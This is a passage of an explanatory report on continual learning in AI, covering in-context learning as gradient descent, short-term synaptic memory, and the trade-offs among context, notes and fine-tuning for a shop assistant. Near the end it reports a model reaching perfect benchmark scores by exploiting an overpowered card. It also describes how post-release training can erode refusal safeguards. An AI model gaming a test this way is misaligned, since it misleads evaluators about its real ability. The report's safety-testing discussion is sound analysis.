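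The result depended heavily on how the program calculated the adjustment. In a variant that added up the products of errors and keys without allowing for overlap between the keys, the Llama model's average fell to 12.6 because the most common patterns in the prompt dominated the change.

Gradient descent can adapt a model without changing its weights. *GradMem* (2026) runs gradient steps on a memory state and passes that state to the model, whose weights all stay frozen.

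### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

In test-time training, engineers build the gradient steps into the network. A bolder claim is that ordinary transformers have learned to carry out gradient descent in their activity. The argument for this claim starts from the same algebra.

Suppose the context contains two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by a new input, 3. A programmer could fit the model y = wx to the examples. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error moves w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which predicts 3. A linear attention layer can make the same prediction without changing its weights. With the inputs as keys and the outputs as values, it computes 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3. Both predictions are half the correct answer, 6.

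*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gave weights that make a linear attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on any linear regression problem, and showed how several layers can carry out several steps. In restricted settings, transformers trained on such problems behaved very much like the constructed ones.

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) addresses this gap. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), a simplified linear transformer trained on regression problems does best when it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step size in each direction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a similar result for a single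 layer of linear attention. These theorems make the account convincing for small linear models, but language models have many layers and use standard attention.

Even for linear regression, trained transformers may use a faster method than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which takes into account the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Speed matters because a transformer has a limited number of layers in which to carry out the steps. If an error of 0.5 halves at every step, it takes nine steps to fall below 0.001. If the error is squared at every step, as in some second-order methods, it takes four.

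Durstewitz and colleagues consider gradient descent an unlikely explanation of in-context learning in language models. They report that the constructions rely on strong assumptions about the weights that real models do not meet, and that in-context learning and gradient descent produce different distributions of outputs. They also doubt that a transformer could fit in the millions of gradient steps that a difficult task would need. This last objection is weaker than the other two, because a trained model starts with what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks, for instance, adapted within a few trials after long training.

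One reply, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), extends the account to standard attention. It proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, in which each example affects the prediction according to its similarity to the query. This is very close to the alternative that Durstewitz and colleagues prefer, the retrieval of similar examples. The sum in the regression example could equally well describe a memory that recalls both stored outputs and weights each by its similarity to the new input. The two accounts give the same formula for a single step from zero and differ only when later steps correct errors left by earlier ones, so testing a single step cannot distinguish them.

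A still broader claim is that any context acts as an implicit weight update. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the context raises that input from 1 to 1.5. The output is 3, just as if the input had stayed at 1 and the weight had risen to 3. More generally, if the context adds d to the input a of a layer with weight matrix W, the effect is the same as adding (Wd)aᵀ/(a · a) to W. This holds for any change in the input, helpful or not, so it isn't evidence of learning. The equivalent weight change is also different for every a, and the network never stores it.

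### Memory in silent neurons

Connections in the brain can also change briefly. After a burst of spikes, calcium left in the sending neuron's terminal can make the next spikes release more neurotransmitter, an effect called facilitation. If the burst uses up the neurotransmitter ready for release, the synapse weakens for a while, which is called depression. Both effects are forms of short-term synaptic plasticity, and they disappear without needing new proteins, in anywhere from a fraction of a second to minutes.

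Facilitation can store information while the neurons are silent. Suppose a burst raises a synapse's chance of releasing neurotransmitter from 0.2 to 0.6, and the increase fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds. After one second without firing, the chance is still 0.41. If every neuron in the population then receives the same brief input, the synapses that took part in the burst respond about twice as strongly as the others, so the response carries information about the memory even though the input has none.

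Some experiments on people fit this idea. Neuroscientists long explained working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, by persistent firing. According to *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans*, firing can be intermittent or absent during the delay before recall. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports an experiment in which people had to remember where a square had appeared. Activity related to the square came and went during the delay, even when people had consciously seen it. When they had not, there was no sign of that activity after about one second. The same paper cites experiments in which an irrelevant image or a magnetic pulse to the head made a remembered item decodable from brain activity again.

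This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A decoder can miss weak firing or firing in a few scattered neurons, and an outside stimulus might amplify that firing instead of reading out the synapses. *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* also notes that people and animals get the task wrong when something interrupts the activity during the delay, which is easier to explain if that activity helps hold the memory.

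Simulations show that silent storage is possible. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Based on Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* describes a network whose background input was reduced until it could not keep firing. An unspecific signal still made the network recall the colour it had been shown. Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026), in *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, simulated 2,000 neurons whose synapses stay active for a few time steps after each spike. In some runs, all firing stopped and then restarted without any input. The state of the synapses at the first moment of silence predicted almost perfectly whether firing would restart, although the neurons' activity at that moment was identical in every run. However, this network did not store any particular item.

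Persistent firing and short-term plasticity can also depend on each other. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* argues that they are not fundamentally separate, because facilitation can help sustain a stable pattern of firing. The firing in turn refreshes the facilitation, so neither stores the memory alone in such a circuit.

Irie and Gershman suggest a more specific biological version of fast weights, in which the weights correspond to AMPA receptors. These receptors carry most of the fast excitation between neurons and can change within seconds. Calcium entering through NMDA receptors supplies the "value" for each update. The rule resembles the error-correcting one if the update strengthens the synapse when calcium is above a threshold set by recent activity and weakens it when calcium is below that threshold. They also describe BTSP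 in these terms, with CA3 activity as the key and input from the entorhinal cortex as a gate. They call the proposal speculative, and its main use so far is to generate hypotheses.

### Why silencing and blocking plasticity are not decisive

Short-term plasticity makes both kinds of experiment on mice harder to interpret. Hattori and colleagues blocked CaMKII, but this left short-term facilitation and depression intact, so fast weights could still have held the expert mice's current values.

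Silencing neurons has the opposite problem. If a value returns after the silence, synapses may have held it, but the result doesn't show whether the synaptic change would have lasted seconds or days. If the value doesn't return, it may still have been in the synapses, because facilitation fades when no firing refreshes it. An experimenter could learn more by varying the length of the silence. The table shows what share of a value would survive, assuming the light stops all the relevant firing and no other region restores the value.

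| Where the value is stored | 1 second of silence | 8 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent firing only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Facilitation with a time constant of 1.5 seconds | 51% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Facilitation with a time constant of 60 seconds | 98% | 88% | 37% |
| Long-term plasticity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Hattori and colleagues' mice, reliance on past rewards largely recovered after about eight seconds of silencing. Facilitation that lasts only a second or two could not explain this recovery, but slower facilitation or firing in another region could. Silencing for much longer would help to distinguish slow facilitation from long-term plasticity, although it might itself change the synapses.

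Comparing two time constants is simpler in a model than in an animal, where several forms of plasticity probably act on the same synapse. A better experiment would vary the length of the silence and use a drug or mutation that affects neurotransmitter release. But the drug or mutation would also affect how the neurons communicate while they are firing, so the experimenter would need to check that ordinary responses stayed normal.

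### The differences that remain

Whether a memory counts as activity or weights can thus depend on how one writes an equation, but its effect on later episodes does not. Ouyang and colleagues' program restores the original weights after each answer, and ParaTTT resets its fast weights at the beginning of every sequence. Both systems therefore adapt only temporarily, as in in-context learning, even though their weights change. Without these resets, the updates would build up from one user's document to the next, so the model could gain lasting knowledge but would also risk catastrophic forgetting.

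In-context learning can still be defined as adaptation with fixed weights if "weights" means the slow weights, which carry over between episodes. A brain has no programmer to end each episode with a reset, so how long a synaptic change lasts determines which later events it can affect. Facilitation that lasts for a minute could carry a value across several trials of a reversal task and be gone by the next day's session.

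A fixed matrix or a small inner network takes less memory than a full record of the context, but the inner network needs extra computation for its gradient steps. Neurons use energy for every spike, so a memory that can persist through pauses in firing may take less energy than one that needs constant firing.

These differences can guide a choice even when the mechanism is unknown. An assistant that must quote a contract word for word needs an exact record, whether its developers call that record activity or weights. A robot adjusting to a slippery floor may need only a fast weight that follows recent errors, provided the weight fades or resets once the robot is back on dry ground.

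## How can an AI system combine the two routes?

Suppose an online shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and starts using new software to process returns. Its AI support assistant has to learn a fact (the new period) and a skill (processing a return through a series of commands in the software). The shop's developers can put each in the assistant's context, keep it in a memory outside the model, or write it into the model's weights.

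Continual learning used to mean only changing a model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has widened to include memories, skill libraries and rules outside the model that can change after its release.

### What to keep in the context

The quickest option is to add the new return period to the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change takes effect at once, and the developers can undo it by deleting a sentence. The fact adds about 20 tokens. A worked example of the skill might add 3,000, or 30 million a day if the assistant handles 10,000 conversations. A shop with a hundred such procedures would add 300,000 tokens to every conversation, and the model would have to pick out the right procedure each time.

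A relevant example in the prompt can help a model a great deal. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on choosing the right software command for a user's request. The model succeeded on 42% of requests without an example and on 100% when the prompt included an expert's answer to the same request. An ordinary example would help less because it wouldn't contain the answer. Still, the model's reasoning was sound in all 50 cases the team checked by hand.

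When a long conversation fills the context, the software around the model often replaces older material with a summary. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a finding by Zahn and Chana that such summaries lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the model should behave.

### What to put in an external memory

An external memory is a searchable store of text. The model looks up entries and reads them in its context, so it still adapts without changing its weights, but the information outlasts the conversation. The shop could store the return period and the new procedure as separate entries, and the assistant would read them only when a customer asks about a return.

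Tablan and colleagues tested whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can fill such a memory from its own experience. The agent handled 97 banking tasks in conversation with a simulated customer and could always search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each task four times and wrote a rule for its memory after each attempt. In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, an openly available model, learning only whether it had succeeded raised the agent's success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

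The test favoured the memory system because the agent met the same tasks again, so it could succeed by remembering a solution, and the feedback was always right. All three researchers work for the company that makes the system. The results are good evidence that notes help with recurring requests, such as returns, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of request.

One model can also use notes written by another. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from reading Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's. If the shop replaces its model, it can keep the notes but would have to repeat any training it did on the old model's weights.

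An external memory needs maintenance, because if it contains both the old and the new return period, it may supply the old one. It also can't fix every failure. Even with the essential policy documents in the prompt, the best models solved only about 40% of the benchmark's tasks. The remaining failures must have come from using the information badly, so a better search would not fix them.

### Generalising from context and from fine-tuning

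Before developers train information into a model's weights, they need to know whether the model will be able to use it as flexibly as information in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through fine-tuning and in context. One data set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. It tended to pick other names that had followed descriptions in its training. When the whole data set was in its context, it picked the right name nearly every time.

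The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. When the facts belonged to a large, consistent system of made-up categories, the fine-tuned model could answer some reversed questions, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to work out the rest by either route.

The team then used in-context learning to improve the training data. A model read the documents in its context and wrote rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which the team added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and beat it on several other tests. Knowledge stored in weights can therefore be used flexibly, but generating the added data takes extra computation before training.

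Fine-tuning does better when there are many examples of a single pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two routes on artificial languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow a grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings and checked whether each model then assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. On other languages, the two routes performed about equally well, and both worked only if the language was close to the original. In-context learning performance also varied more with model size and with the symbols in the language.

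The return period is a single statement with many consequences. For example, someone who bought a coat on the 3rd can return it until the 17th. It therefore makes sense to state the period in the context, or to train the model on data that spell out such consequences. The returns procedure is a better candidate for fine-tuning, because the shop will soon have records of hundreds of correctly processed returns.

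### Distilling context into weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without some information as it would with it. The developers use two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the new information C and a question q, while the student receives only the question. Training then adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

KL( p(y | C, q) ‖ p_θ(y | q) ),

which measures how far the student's probabilities for each answer y are from the teacher's.

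Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a coat. The teacher, which has the new policy in its context, gives "14 days" a probability of 95%, and the student gives it 10%, so training changes the student's weights a lot. If the customer asks about shoe sizes, the policy makes no difference and the two copies already give the same answer. Training on that question therefore helps keep the student's answer unchanged.

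Shenfeld and colleagues added on-policy data to this method. The student writes its own answer to each question, and the teacher, which has seen an expert's answer, supplies target probabilities for every token. This gives the benefits of on-policy training without a reward. The teacher's answers were also closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned model's were (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). If forgetting depends on that distance, as *RL's Razor* proposed, the method should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning.

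The team tested the method on facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, don't mention the stored facts outright.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
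| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91 | 100 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a real search sometimes finds the wrong article. If the search found the right article 90% of the time and the model failed in all other cases, the score on direct questions would be 82%, lower than the score for self-distillation.

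The team also taught one model three skills in a row: answering science questions, using software tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills, although the team acknowledges that some loss of prior abilities remains. In another experiment, the team took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it on medical data that contained only final answers. Fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

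Self-distillation uses about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. Its gains also depend on how well the model learns in context. The method did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step also proved hard. For the shop, self-distillation could make a returns procedure permanent if the assistant can already follow it from an example, but it is unlikely to add an ability that no example brings out.

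Each new document also requires its own training data and training run, as *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The Doc-to-LoRA method avoids this by training a second network to read a document and directly produce a low-rank weight change. However, it has no explicit way to revise knowledge already in the weights, which the shop would need to do if it later changed the return period to 21 days.

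Two other designs deal with a series of updates. *Cortex* (2026) stores the questions from earlier updates and replays them during later ones. The model generates new answers each time, so the answers don't need to be stored. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model learns to choose which of its layers to change for each new text. Its reward depends on both what it learns and what it forgets.

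### Changing only a few weights

Another way to limit forgetting is to change only a small fraction of the weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a language model in which one layer is a table with a million slots. The model looks up only a few dozen slots for each token. The slots work like the keys and values in a transformer's context, except that they are weights and keep their contents between conversations.

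Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes severe forgetting, because some of those slots also do general work such as handling grammar. The team therefore gave each slot the score

(share of the new fact's lookups) × ln[(B + 1)/(b + 1)],

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. They trained only the slots with the highest scores. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that receives 4% of the lookups but appears in 900 of the ordinary batches scores 0.004. A slot that receives only 1% of the lookups but appears in 4 ordinary batches scores 0.053, so the program would change the second slot first.

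The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing at most 500 slots at a time. With this sparse method, the model's score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with low-rank adaptation and by 89% when the team trained all the weights, though the model learned no more of the new facts with either method. The sparse method used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, but the model still forgot less with it when all the methods used the same optimiser. The team also tried many settings for each method, so poorly chosen settings probably don't explain the gap.

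The main model had only 1.3 billion parameters and was trained with its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing models and also reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Like Wu and Maass's model of the hippocampus, the method changes very little for each new memory, but it picks slots rarely used for other knowledge rather than random ones.

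### When to write, and how to protect old skills

A weight update is worth making only if the information stays useful long enough. Suppose preparing, running and testing an update takes as much compute as processing 900 million tokens. If the update removes the 3,000-token example from 10,000 conversations a day, it saves that much compute in 30 days. That makes sense for software the shop will use for years, but not for a return period that applies only until the end of a sale.

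The shop could therefore use several memories that change at different speeds, much as the brain does according to the theory of complementary learning systems. It could write a note on the first day, train a small removable module after a few weeks, and change the main weights only when it next updates the whole model. Chua and colleagues' chain of fast and slow weights does something similar automatically, but they tested it only on small reinforcement-learning agents. Self-distillation already uses two speeds in a limited way, because the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's and so change more slowly.

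Some information comes in a form that can't be put in notes or a prompt. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, the company introduced 25 product configurations, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store it all or to retrain the models repeatedly from scratch. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

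Researchers disagree about how well the standard protections work in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a model trained on new documents lost about as much of its earlier ability with penalties, low learning rates, low-rank updates or replay as with plain fine-tuning. But Joshi and colleagues largely prevented forgetting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and Hou and colleagues kept it close to negligible in a model with 10 billion parameters by using a small amount of replay and a careful learning-rate schedule. These experiments differ in what the model had to learn and in which old abilities the teams measured. The shop's developers would therefore have to test the protections on their own model and include skills unrelated to returns in those tests.

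### Do deployed models learn from use?

Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026 and Tablan and colleagues that July wrote that deployed models still had fixed weights. Tablan and colleagues added that developers update those weights infrequently, if at all. Developers do release new versions, which can include what they have learned from earlier use. But when a leading assistant remembers a customer's preference from last week, it is probably using a stored note, not changed weights. This account relies on researchers' general descriptions, because companies don't publish every detail of how they run their models.

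### What neuroscience could add

Durstewitz and colleagues think this division between rare training and fixed deployment is a weakness. In a 2025 article, they argue that the world changes on timescales from milliseconds to years, and that brains cope because their activity and synapses also change across this range. They recommend that AI researchers borrow neural dynamics that can hold information and reorganise quickly, synapses that learn from a single event, and plasticity at several speeds. They also suggest learning basic skills first and then stabilising them, so that later learning can build on them without changing the whole network.

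Most of this is a research agenda. The table lists the closest tests so far.

| Proposal | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Hold information on attractors | Recurrent networks whose training encouraged line attractors and similar structures beat other designs, including the widely used LSTM, on tests of long-range memory |
| Learn from one event, as in behavioural time scale plasticity | Wu and Maass's simulated network stored thousands of patterns after one presentation each |
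| Change weights at several speeds | Chua and colleagues' agents did better in gradually changing environments |
| Use animal tasks as benchmarks | Reversal tasks revealed that language models kept making outdated choices |

The gains over other AI methods in the first and third rows were reported in networks far smaller than a commercial language model. Some commercial models now use error-correcting fast weights, a form of rapid plasticity, which came from a different line of research.

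Durstewitz now leads a project to develop the proposals further. According to idw's *Biological intelligence as the basis for new AI systems*, the German government is funding it with 1.6 million euros over three years. The team plans to train models to reproduce recordings from animals' brains, identify the learning principles in the models and transfer those principles to AI.

The article also claimed that the flexibility of even small animal brains was "still unmet" by the most advanced AI. Evidence from July 2026 supported this. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based game. The models could take notes, and the researchers chose an obscure game so that the models were unlikely to have memorised it (Epoch AI, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*). The models did not improve over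 30 games and scored far below expert players.

That changed within months. In October, Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores on over half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. Soon afterwards, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten games. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, they improved almost as much as people did.

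The 2025 judgement is therefore out of date as a general claim, but it may still hold for some tasks. The reversal experiments that found rigid behaviour used models from before this improvement, and a board game allows far more time for thought than escaping from a predator.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

These results also support the opposing view that larger models, longer contexts and better notes may be enough. The models in the board-game test improved through practice and note-taking. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how agents learn during long tasks, found that learning speed roughly doubled every three months across model generations. Notes are also easy to correct, and they carry over to the next model, while every weight update risks making the model forget things it had learned.

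On this view, developers still change weights, but centrally, when they train each new model. The improvement between July and the end of the year came with new models, so slow training probably made the fast learning possible, as in meta-reinforcement learning. The developers of the shop's assistant would then write good notes and wait for a better model, without ever needing to train the assistant separately.

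The view is strongest for facts and for procedures that a person could write down. It is weaker for Bosch's sensor data, which would not fit into any prompt, and for cases like the banking tasks, where a model has the right information and still fails. It is also weaker where a model needs training before it can use the evidence. Zeng and Wang's open models, for example, rarely generalised from one error until they were fine-tuned to do so. A new general-purpose model might solve such problems, but a company with an unusual task can't count on it.

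It is hard to say how much each route contributes in practice, because tests of learning over time are so recent. In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning Bench* that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed, and introduced their own.

### Testing a system that changes after release

Developers test a model's safety before they release it, but the results apply only to the weights they tested. Hou and colleagues cite the TRACE benchmark, in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened their safety behaviour, general abilities and ability to follow instructions. The shop could therefore make its assistant less safe by training it to process returns. Other work in the same survey suggests that freezing a model's lowest layers largely prevents recoverable forgetting. Recoverable forgetting still matters for safety, because a customer could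 get past a weakened safeguard before more training restores it.

Tablan and colleagues therefore list a new round of evaluation and safety testing among the drawbacks of every weight update. Frequent updates make testing harder because small losses can add up. Suppose developers accept any update that lowers the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests by at most 0.5 percentage points. After 20 updates, the refusal rate could have fallen by 10 points even though every update passed. Developers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. A small test could also miss a real decline. If an update raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 200 dangerous requests would find four failures on average instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

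If only the context changes, clearing it restores the system that passed the tests. A lasting memory removes this protection because its notes also affect later conversations. If the assistant wrongly concludes that it should approve refunds without checking the order and stores that as a rule, it may repeat the mistake for weeks. In Tablan and colleagues' system, other agents can read the same memory, so an error could spread to them. The system filters out malicious entries, and in the banking experiment the agent could add notes only after a conversation ended, which kept its confident mistakes from going straight into memory.

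Bad notes are still easier to fix than bad weights. A person can read a note and delete it, while the effects of a weight update may be spread across millions of numbers. Developers can restore a saved copy of the weights, but the model then also loses everything useful it has learned since. If they kept the update in a separate module, they can remove just that module. Whichever route they choose, they need to test the assistant with the notes and modules it uses, because an assistant with an empty memory may behave differently.
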